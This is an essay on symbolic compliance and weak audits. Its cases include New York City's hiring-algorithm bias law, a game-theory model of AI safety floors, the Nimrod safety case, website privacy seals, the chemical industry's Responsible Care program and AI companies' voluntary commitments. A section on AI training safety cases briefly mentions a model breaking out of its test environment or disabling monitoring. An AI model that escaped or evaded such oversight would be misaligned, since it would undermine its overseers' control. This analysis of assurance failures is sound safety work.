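A strict audit can make a firm safer before anyone acts on the result. Some of the dirtiest factories in Gujarat cut their pollution once they could no longer choose a lenient auditor. When a requirement is easy to meet, however, firms can respond with less effort by deciding that it does not apply to them, leaving the safety work to another company, or producing the required documents and coming to believe them.

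### Symbolic compliance

Symbolic compliance means adopting the visible measures a rule requires without changing the conduct the rule is meant to change. For example, an AI developer might write a policy on dangerous models, appoint a committee to apply it and keep minutes of the meetings, while its managers go on choosing release dates as they did before.

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in a 1977 article, *Institutionalized Organizations*, that organisations often set up departments and procedures because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them, whether or not they help with the work. This makes an organisation look legitimate, which helps it attract money and support. If the official procedures get in the way, staff keep them on paper and work differently in practice. Meyer and Rowan called this separation "decoupling", and noted that organisations protect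 it by discouraging close inspection.

An audit ought to expose gaps between a firm's policies and its practice, but Power's *The Audit Society* explains why it often doesn't. Auditors seldom have time to examine the work itself, so they examine the firm's system for controlling the work, using the documents that system produces. Firms then learn to produce the documents that auditors look for. Power thought that staff might treat the audit as a ritual and ignore it, or might take it so seriously that they neglected whatever auditors could not measure.

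Companies gain most from symbolic compliance when the law rewards it. In many fields, from pollution to employment, American law reduces or removes a company's liability if it can show that it had an "effective" internal compliance program. Krawiec (2003) argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that there was little evidence that these programs reduce misconduct, and growing evidence that many are largely window-dressing. A company can easily copy the outward signs of an effective program, such as a code of conduct, but courts and regulators find it hard to tell whether a program works, especially after something has gone wrong.

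An invented example shows how this can leave people worse off than if the law gave no credit. Suppose a company can gain $5 million by breaking a rule, with a 20 percent chance of a $40 million fine. The expected fine is $8 million, so the company obeys. Now suppose the fine would be halved if the company had a compliance program that costs $500,000 and changes nothing. The expected cost of breaking the rule, including the program, falls to $4.5 million, so the company breaks it. This can happen even if the company's customers have never heard of the program, as long as a judge accepts it.

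Managers may also want an ineffective program even when it would hurt the company. Krawiec notes that managers can benefit from misconduct while bearing few of the losses. An executive whose bonus depends on releasing a model by December might prefer a safety committee that never delays anything, even though shareholders would pay for an accident.

Even companies that already behave well have to buy the usual compliance program, because any large organisation will eventually have an employee who breaks the law, and the penalty is harsher for a company without the program. Krawiec accepts that most managers probably do want to prevent violations. But symbolic compliance is hard to recognise from outside, because a sincere company and a cynical one may have the same documents.

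### A hiring audit that nobody can fail

According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It took effect in July 2023 and covers employers who use certain software to screen job applicants or choose employees for promotion. These employers must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell applicants that software will assess them. Fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

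The auditor calculates how people of different sexes and races fare when the employer uses the software. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate is four-fifths of the men's, so their "impact ratio" is 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, although this is only a rule of thumb.

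Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so software cannot fail the audit for being biased. An employer whose software has a ratio of 0.3 complies as fully as one whose software has a ratio of 1, provided it publishes the figure. Lawmakers hoped that publishing the ratios would lead applicants to avoid employers with bad results and employers to look for fairer software.

This made the audit easy to pass but risky to publish. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, or draw the attention of the federal agency that enforces discrimination law. A single continuing violation fined at $1,500 a day for a full year would cost an employer $547,500, and Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer's lawyers might reasonably conclude that breaking the city's law was safer than publishing a low ratio.

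### Employers who decide the law does not apply

Many employers did not have to make that choice, because the city's rules let them decide for themselves whether the law covered them. The rules apply only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that weights the software's score at 50 percent and an interview at 30 percent must commission an audit, but if it reverses those weights, it can use the same software without one, unless it also lets the score overrule other conclusions. Outsiders cannot see the weights, and they have no formal way under the law to challenge the employer's judgment.

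Few employers published audit results or notices to applicants. Two months after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black could find only five companies' results, even with tips from lawyers and auditors (*NYC AI Audit Law*). In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers, for up to half an hour each, as a determined job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both.

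These counts do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law by failing to publish an audit. Some may not have used such software, some may have put the report where the students could not find it, and others may have commissioned an audit and kept the result private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether a company's silence is legal. Most employers in their sample had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for shops or warehouses.

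Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, which suggests that its definition of covered software mattered a lot. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its software was not the kind the law covered. Another said that it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York. The law changed that employer's conduct, but nobody knows whether applicants benefited, because human recruiters can also be biased and no law requires employers to publish audits of them.

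A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues found more reports, but publication still appeared to be rare. By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of work, they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had published a report, although an industry report found that more than 98 percent used software to track applicants. That comparison probably exaggerates how many companies were avoiding the law, because tracking software does not always score or select people.

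### What the published results left out

Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from the results employers published, only nine were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, and possibly most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit of software that the law covered and then declined to publish the audit. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had taken its report down before their search began. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

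Selective publication could produce this pattern even if half of all tools were biased. Suppose 200 employers each audit one tool, and 100 of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If 30 employers publish good results and only one publishes a bad one, 97 percent of the published results will be good. An applicant who read all the reports would badly underestimate how common bias is, even if every auditor was honest and every report accurate. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers published selectively, but their evidence is consistent with it.

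*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) reports that the city's rules also largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer can exclude data from certain periods if it discloses this. Most employers lease their software from another company, so neither they nor their auditors can usually examine how it works or what data its maker trained it on.

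Missing data can change an audit's result. In the example of 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 20 women applied without stating their sex, and the software rejected all of them. The women's true success rate would be 40 out of 120, or 33 percent, and the impact ratio would be 0.67 instead of 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that such gaps were common enough that many audited tools could fall below the four-fifths level without the audit detecting it.

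Some people inferred more from the law than its contents supported. Gerchick and colleagues quote early news coverage which said that employers would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist", which the law does not require. Gerchick and colleagues also found that employers and software companies described the audits as fuller evaluations than they were. This could easily have misled applicants, but nobody measured what applicants believed or whether it changed where they applied. Few ordinary applicants can have read an audit, since even the students who went looking for them struggled to find them.

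### The city's own check

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement over the law's first two years "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

The department reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The department could have used its official workbook for such reviews and consulted the city's technology office, but it did neither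 in these cases. Both accounts come from firms that advise employers on compliance and benefit when employers worry about enforcement, but they agree on the main figures.

The department otherwise relied mostly on complaints, and it received very few. The comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's hotline about hiring software. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. In one case, the person who answered told the caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

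The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do more. It agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that didn't depend on them, or to investigate all the potential violations the comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law did not let the department investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller concluded that it did.

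The department's reply shows false assurance more clearly than any available evidence about applicants. A lack of complaints is weak evidence of good behaviour when most test calls get lost and applicants who never learn that software assessed them cannot complain about it. Reviewing 32 companies that had published audits could reveal little about companies that had published none. It also gave employers another reason not to publish, since the city checked only published audits.

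This evidence does not show that Local Law 144 did more harm than having no law. Without the law, the department would not have checked hiring software at all, and researchers would not have had 116 audits to study. Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination.

### When a low standard shifts work to another company

Often one company develops a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for use in, say, hospitals or banks. Either can spend money to make the final product safer. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use game theory in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* to examine what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one company or both.

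In the simplest version of their model, the creator first builds in a certain amount of safety, *a*. The downstream firm sees this and adds a further amount, *b*. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals the total, *a* + *b*. Each company's costs rise with the square of what it contributes, which means that each additional improvement costs more than the last. If the two share revenue equally, their profits are

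creator: ½ × (*a* + *b*) − *a*²

downstream firm: ½ × (*a* + *b*) − *b*²

Without regulation, each company contributes until a little more safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Both companies contribute 0.25, so the product's total safety is 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator bars the downstream firm from selling any product with a safety level below 0.40. Products already exceed this minimum, at 0.50, but the creator can now contribute nothing to safety, knowing that the downstream firm will have to make up the difference. Total safety falls to 0.40. The creator's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it no longer has any costs, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.20. The downstream firm's profit drops to 0.04, which is still better than leaving the market.

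The creator contributes nothing only because the floor removes the penalty for contributing less. Without the floor, the downstream firm would still add only 0.25 if the creator contributed nothing, and the creator's profit would fall to 0.125.

| Minimum level of safety | Creator contributes | Downstream firm adds | Total safety | Creator's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
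| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the final product, imposed on the downstream firm alone | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 for the creator and 1 for the final product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Laufer and colleagues give the results with no floor and with two floors. The figures for a floor of 0.40 come from their formulas, with the revenue split fixed at equal shares. In their own example of a harmful floor, the floor is 0.49 and the companies bargain over the split.

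The same formulas show that the lowest floors are harmless. With an equal split, the creator gains by contributing nothing only if the floor is above 0.375. Below that, it would lose too much revenue, so it doesn't change its contribution and safety stays at 0.50. Floors between 0.375 and 0.50, just below what companies were already achieving, reduce safety. A floor above 0.50 raises total safety, although the creator may still contribute less than it used to. A regulator who wanted to avoid controversy might well choose a floor just below 0.50, because it appears to require nothing new of anyone.

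Higher floors on both companies leave both better off. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. They could not achieve this with an informal promise. Once the creator had contributed 0.50, the downstream firm would earn more, 0.3125, by adding 0.25 instead of the promised 0.50, and the creator's profit would fall to 0.125. The creator can foresee this, so it never makes the larger contribution. An enforced floor lets each company count on the other, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

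Laufer and colleagues prove that, with any costs of this form, there is always some floor that reduces safety when it applies only to the downstream firm, as long as both companies get a share of the revenue. The range of harmful floors is wider when the creator's share is larger. The effect also appears in simulations where companies choose how much to invest in both performance and safety. In one example with a single creator and three downstream firms, a floor on the downstream firms made two of the three products less safe, and adding a floor for the creator prevented this.

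In the model, the regulator sees exactly how safe each product is and enforces the floor perfectly, no company can fake compliance, and nobody misreads an audit. The result therefore supports the claim that a weak requirement can be worse than none, but not that false assurance is the reason. The model is also not based on data. A real creator may sell directly to the public, fear lawsuits, or serve thousands of firms with different needs. A downstream firm left with a profit of 0.04 would probably demand a larger share of the revenue, which would make the creator less keen to cut its contribution.

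Replacing the perfectly enforced floor with a weak audit could make the outcome worse. Suppose the creator contributes nothing because it believes the audit will force the downstream firm to reach 0.40. If the audit is so lenient that any product passes, the downstream firm adds only the 0.25 it prefers, and total safety falls to 0.25, half the level without any rule. Laufer and colleagues do not consider this case, but it follows from their formulas if the creator is mistaken about the audit. The party that relies on the audit and becomes less careful would then be another AI company. A creator that knew the audit was worthless would contribute 0.25 as before.

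### The Nimrod safety case

Paperwork can also mislead people inside an organisation about their own equipment. On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire extinguisher.

The aircraft had a safety case, a documented argument that it was acceptably safe to fly. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with a team from the Ministry of Defence, and the company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish", full of errors and missing the main dangers. The safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the passages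 quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

In a speech to nuclear engineers, published as *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) says that the Nimrod safety case left 40 percent of the risks open or without proper remedies, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Officials nevertheless accepted it as complete during a slide presentation. He says such safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security.

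The inquiry's findings make it less clear whether the poor safety case led to complacency or the reverse. The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That belief came before the safety case and turned the work on it into a box-ticking exercise. Very few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew that the document existed, so it cannot have made most of them less careful. If it gave anyone false assurance, it was probably the officials responsible for the fleet, who could now point to a finished analysis.

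The Nimrod safety case was a disaster compared with a competent one, because the people who prepared it had the best opportunity anyone had to identify the danger and missed it. It is harder to show that the aircraft would have been safer with no safety case. The faulty design dated back decades, fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had alarmed nobody, and the ministry was distracted by reorganisation and budget cuts. Officials might have looked harder at the aircraft without the assurance of a safety case, but they had not done so before it existed.

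Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. Consultants, some of whom had never seen the equipment, wrote very long documents, partly to justify their fees. They gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and tended to argue that the equipment was safe instead of looking for reasons it might not be. Auditors usually checked whether the safety case had been written using the correct process, not whether its argument was sound. After the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, an expert witness had also complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

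He called safety cases "invaluable" and proposed keeping them but renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would start from the dangers, and making them short and easy to understand. He also wanted the regulator and the armed services to write them instead of industry, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment.

### Safety cases for AI training

AI developers write safety cases too, and Transluce expects to see some of OpenAI's. A developer might prepare one before a long training run to argue that the model could not break out of its test environment or disable the company's monitoring during the run. Several of the problems with the Nimrod safety case could easily recur in these safety cases.

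A team that needs approval to start training has a reason to argue that the run is safe. It may also feel that the run is "safe anyway" because earlier models caused no disaster. That argument would be weaker than it was for the Nimrod, which had been the same type of aircraft for 30 years, because a new model may have abilities that none of its predecessors had.

The engineers who watch the training run may know that a monitoring system often breaks, or that staff have stopped reading its alerts. If specialists elsewhere in the company write the safety case without asking them, it may describe controls that do not work in practice. A safety case for a model can also go out of date much faster than one for an aircraft. Haddon-Cave criticised safety-case authors for describing old aircraft as designed and ignoring decades of wear. A model can change substantially within weeks of training,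 so an argument based on tests of an early version may no longer hold by the end of the run.

Length is also likely to be a problem, since developers can now use AI to produce hundreds of pages of plausible argument with little effort. The reviewer in Bańka and Chudziak's experiment approved far more flawed documents as the documents grew longer. A developer could therefore make its safety case both more impressive and harder to check without intending to mislead anyone.

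Haddon-Cave's advice to write safety cases in-house needs care when applied to AI developers. For the Nimrod, it meant moving the work from the manufacturer to the people who would fly the aircraft and to their regulator. An AI developer is itself the manufacturer, so an in-house safety case leaves the argument with the party that most wants approval. The developer's engineers still have to contribute because they know the system best, but someone without a stake in the training run should test their assumptions. Haddon-Cave cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly, who warned that organisations often have people who can build a safety case but nobody who can challenge one.

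A careful reviewer could have found the Nimrod's fatal fault by inspecting the aircraft, because engineers already knew that leaking fuel and hot pipes are dangerous together. Researchers do not yet have a comparable list of what can go wrong inside a model during training. An honest, concise and well-informed AI safety case could still miss the hazard that matters, and readers might trust it more than the Nimrod safety case because it was much better written.

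## Who joins voluntary safety programs, and what members then do

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary safety program, so what outsiders can learn from a certificate depends partly on which companies wanted one. Some critics say that careless companies are more likely to join, and others say that joining makes companies more careless. These complaints are easy to confuse, but finding that members are more careless than other companies would not show that joining made them so, just as the above-average weight of people in weight-loss clubs does not show that the clubs made them heavier.

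If careless companies join and carry on as before, the program does harm only by misleading people who trust its members. But the program can also hurt people who have never heard of it if joining makes companies more careless.

### Why an easy certificate attracts the wrong companies

Economists call the tendency of the wrong people to sign up "adverse selection". In insurance, for example, bad drivers may want more cover than good ones. Certificates can have the same problem, because a company that customers already trust gains little from a seal of approval, while one they would otherwise avoid may gain a lot. The distrusted company has to improve to pass a strict audit, but if the audit is easy, it can buy the seal without improving.

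The weak audit in the earlier example passed 98 percent of safe systems and 90 percent of unsafe ones. Assuming every developer applied, a system that passed had a 72 percent chance of being safe. Suppose instead that developers seek certificates for only 20 percent of the 700 safe systems but for 60 percent of the 300 unsafe ones. The auditor then certifies 137 safe systems and 162 unsafe ones. A certified system now has only a 46 percent chance of being safe, compared with 80 percent for an uncertified one, so a well-informed buyer would treat the certificate as a warning.

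With the same applicants, a strict audit can still leave certified systems safer on average than uncertified ones. If it passes only 20 percent of the unsafe systems, 79 percent of certified systems are safe, compared with 68 percent of uncertified systems. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, gives the general rule that a certificate should raise a reader's confidence only if trustworthy firms are more likely to hold one than untrustworthy firms.

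### TRUSTe's website seals

Edelman tested this rule on TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals for websites to display on their registration and checkout pages. A site paid up to $7,999 a year, vouched for its own practices, disclosed what information it collected, and agreed to join TRUSTe's complaints process. Some of TRUSTe's rules only repeated existing law, such as the duty to let people unsubscribe from emails. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had revoked just two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change its practices.

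Edelman measured how certified sites behaved using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software gave a different email address to each web form it found and counted the messages each address received. It installed sites' downloadable programs on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. It also looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman compared sites with and without seals among roughly half a million of the most popular sites.

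| Sites | Number | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The link was weaker but still statistically significant when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or email sign-up forms. He made this comparison because TRUSTe's customers may have run complicated sites, which can fail an automated test in more ways than a simple page can.

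BBBOnLine, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, charged about as much as TRUSTe but checked more. An applicant had to belong to a local branch of the bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen privacy rules. Edelman concludes that this seal had some positive value, but his evidence is thin. Three sites with the seal were bad, when the average rate would predict about seven, and a difference that small could be due to chance. In his published regression on sites with downloads or sign-up forms, those with the seal were more likely to be bad, though again not significantly. The comparison gives good reason to distrust TRUSTe's laxer seal but only weak evidence that BBBOnLine's stricter one worked.

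The stricter seal also did badly as a business. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants. It later closed the program to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had chosen to take part.

Edelman's main comparison measured behaviour only once, so it cannot show whether bad sites sought the seal or sites became worse after getting it. His historical data favour the first explanation. He checked how sites on old lists of TRUSTe's members behaved when SiteAdvisor tested them years later. None of the 61 sites on the July 1998 list was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8 percent of the January 2000 list and 3.4 percent of the January 2006 list. If holding a seal made sites worse, the earliest members should have been among the worst. Sixty-one sites are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern fits a program that began with respectable members and then attracted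 companies that wanted to benefit from their reputation.

TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. This is a fair objection to part of the study, since a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman answered that users took the seal as a sign of good business practice in general. TRUSTe also said that one of the four bad sites Edelman named was on its customer list by mistake and had never displayed a seal, and that two others had left the program. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

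Hundreds of sites kept paying to renew the seal, although customers should eventually have learned to ignore it if it was worthless. Edelman suggests that some users never learned that the seal meant little, while others learned slowly and kept trusting it because of its early members. Websites can measure a seal's effect by showing it to only some visitors, so their renewals are indirect evidence that it won them customers. In TRUSTe's advertising, one client said the seal had increased registrations. This is some of the better evidence that people relied on a weak certificate, although nobody measured how many of them would otherwise have stayed away from a bad site.

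### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

American chemical companies created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association required all its members to adopt the program, which contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning.

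Members chose their own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes" without saying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

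In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox examined 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the emissions that plants must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency and gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

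Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and type of business were more likely to be members, as were larger companies, companies with well-known names, and those in dirtier parts of the industry. This supports the claim that members were worse to begin with, but it is weaker evidence that dirty companies joined to hide. Many members already belonged to the trade association when it adopted the program, so they had not joined for the program's sake. King and Lenox found little sign that companies that entered or left after 1990 differed from existing members, or that dirty companies were rushing to join. They add that members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

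Members also improved more slowly than non-members. But when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the study, so it could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox urge caution about claiming that the program did harm, but are more confident that it did not speed up members' progress.

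The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn activists' and officials' attention to companies outside it. If so, the program reduced pollution among non-members, and someone simply comparing the two groups would mistake this benefit for a failure by members.

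### Separating the program from its members

Companies that find it hard to cut pollution may be the ones that join, and they would then lag behind non-members whether or not the program had any effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this problem in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying.

When a company joins, all its plants become members. If Dow Chemical joined partly because of local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, its plant in Louisiana would become a member too, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. If many such plants pollute more than similar plants outside the program, membership itself is more likely to be the cause. Economists call a factor like the pressure in New Jersey an "instrument". Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used other instruments, such as whether a company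 had belonged to the trade association before the program existed.

An early version of their study covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. Before the correction, membership was associated with about 20 percent more toxic air pollution per employee. The correction shrank the difference to between 3 and 5 percent, and it was no longer statistically significant. In their main estimate, the plausible range ran from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. Most of the original difference therefore seems to have come from the kind of company that joined.

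The version they published in 2013 used a larger sample of 3,278 plants and reached a harsher conclusion. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year. This is the strongest evidence from Responsible Care that a weak program can make its members behave worse. As King and Lenox had suggested, a company might do less to cut pollution because membership protects it from regulators and campaigners.

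However, the estimate went from no clear effect to 16 percent between two versions of the study, so it must depend heavily on the sample and the instruments. The method also assumes that pressure on one plant does not directly affect pollution at another. If Dow responded to complaints in New Jersey by moving its dirtiest work to Louisiana, pollution at the Louisiana plant would rise for reasons unrelated to the program, but the estimate would wrongly include that increase in the program's effect.

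### Fewer accidents

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, estimated that membership in Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the program gave a reduction only about a fifth as large. Both estimates contradict the idea that members became more careless in general.

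Companies have a stronger interest in preventing accidents than in reducing pollution. An explosion can destroy a company's plant and kill its staff, while neighbours bear most of the harm from legal emissions. A program without penalties may still help companies do what they already want to do, by spreading good advice.

The benefit may not have lasted. In *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the program helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

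In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to others after the industry set up its program, apparently because outsiders had become less inclined to blame the whole industry. Outsiders had some reason to be reassured about accidents if members really were having fewer of them, even though the pollution studies make this change look like false assurance.

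### What changed when outside auditors arrived

The chemical industry first tried having companies review one another. From 1996, people from other companies examined a member's procedures but did not check whether it was obeying the law. In a 1998 test described by Li and colleagues, the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, contacted members' plants. Only a quarter were willing and able to share information that the program required them to make public.

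In 2002 the association approved mandatory certification by independent auditors. When Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported on Lenox's research, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security program with outside verification. Certification became compulsory in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete the first round and had to renew every three years.

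If auditors made a difference, members' plants should have improved more after 2005 than plants outside the program. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on average. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Li and colleagues mentioned in 2014 that an early draft of the pollution study had suggested lower emissions after certification, but the published study did not find this.

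These results suggest that bringing in independent auditors is not enough, although the studies could have missed a small improvement from certification. The auditors certified management practices, and a plant can have well-organised procedures for controlling pollution and still emit a great deal. Government regulation had also caught up with many of the program's requirements by 2002, so auditors may have been checking things that most plants already did. The studies offer no evidence that certification made companies worse.

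Outside certification has had better results under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Li and colleagues cite two studies which found that certified plants reduced their pollution more than other plants. ISO 14001 also certifies management systems, so the poor results from Responsible Care do not hold for all such audits. One possible reason for the difference is that plants chose to seek ISO 14001 certification, while Responsible Care imposed auditors on companies that were already members.

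King and Lenox cite a nuclear industry program as an example with stronger backing. American nuclear operators formed their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which twice passed its findings about a member to the federal regulator. The regulator carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. A chemical company that ignored Responsible Care faced no comparable threat.

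### AI companies' promises to the White House

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The government set up no way to check whether the companies kept them, or to tell the public. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company on what it had publicly shown it had done.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent. The six highest scores, all at least 60 percent, belonged to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. All the companies had made commitments under the same program, so a customer could infer very little about what a company would do from the fact that it had signed.

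The scores call for caution because the commitments were often worded too vaguely to establish what a company had to do. The scores also depend on what companies published, so a company that did the work without publishing anything would score badly, and one that ignored its own impressive policy might score well. According to the paper, it was still highly uncertain from public information two years later what companies had done to keep their promises.

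These scores do not support either complaint about voluntary programs. They cover only companies that signed, so they cannot show whether signatories were more careless than others, and they include no measurements from before 2023, so they cannot show whether signing changed behaviour. If anything, they are evidence against adverse selection, since the companies that also joined the Forum, a second voluntary body, scored highest. But these companies are also some of the largest AI developers, with the most staff to write and publish policies.

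Adverse selection may matter less among leading AI companies than it did among websites, because there are so few of them. The heads of six leading companies all signed the White House accord of 2026, so readers cannot tell from the signatures which companies are more careful. Adverse selection could be more serious where developers decide separately whether to take part, as under California's voluntary tier for AI verifiers.

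### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can also stay fully compliant by changing its promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing the risks of its models. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

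A serious argument for this exception is that if one careful developer stops while its rivals carry on, companies that may take less care will build the same dangerous technology a little later. The developer that stopped also loses the money and influence it could have used to make the technology safer. The AI companies in Laufer and colleagues' model had a similar problem, because neither could afford to spend more on safety without an enforced rule that bound the other.

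The argument against this exception is that a pledge to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing. A company far ahead of its rivals can stop for a few months and lose little. The temptation to release an unsafe model is greatest in a close race, which is when the exception applies. Every developer in the race can also cite the others as its reason for continuing, so if they all keep the exception, none of them has promised to pause in a close race.

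The revision affects what people can learn from an audit. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own policy might have had to fail a decision in January and pass the same decision in March. The auditor could be just as thorough both times, and a customer who saw only the two results would think the company had become safer. The revision is not evidence that Anthropic was more careless than companies that had never made such a pledge, or that making the pledge had caused it to take less care.

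Customers who remember the old pledge may keep relying on it, but Anthropic changed its policy openly, which gives them a chance to adjust. A company that left the pledge on its website while privately expecting to break it would mislead customers more.

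## When regulators rely on someone else's audit

A regulator that trusts a weak audit may stop inspecting a whole industry, while a hospital that trusts one may skip a single trial. Ending inspections leaves people at risk even if they have never heard of the audit. But few regulators have the resources to examine every firm themselves, so they have good reason to use other people's work.

### How an audit can add to inspections or replace them

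In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 systems are unsafe. Suppose a regulator has enough staff to inspect 200 a year, and its inspectors never miss a fault. With no audits, it inspects at random and finds about 60 unsafe systems.

If every system first goes through the strict audit, 254 fail, and 240 of those are unsafe. The regulator inspects 200 of the failures and finds about 189 unsafe systems, more than three times as many as before.

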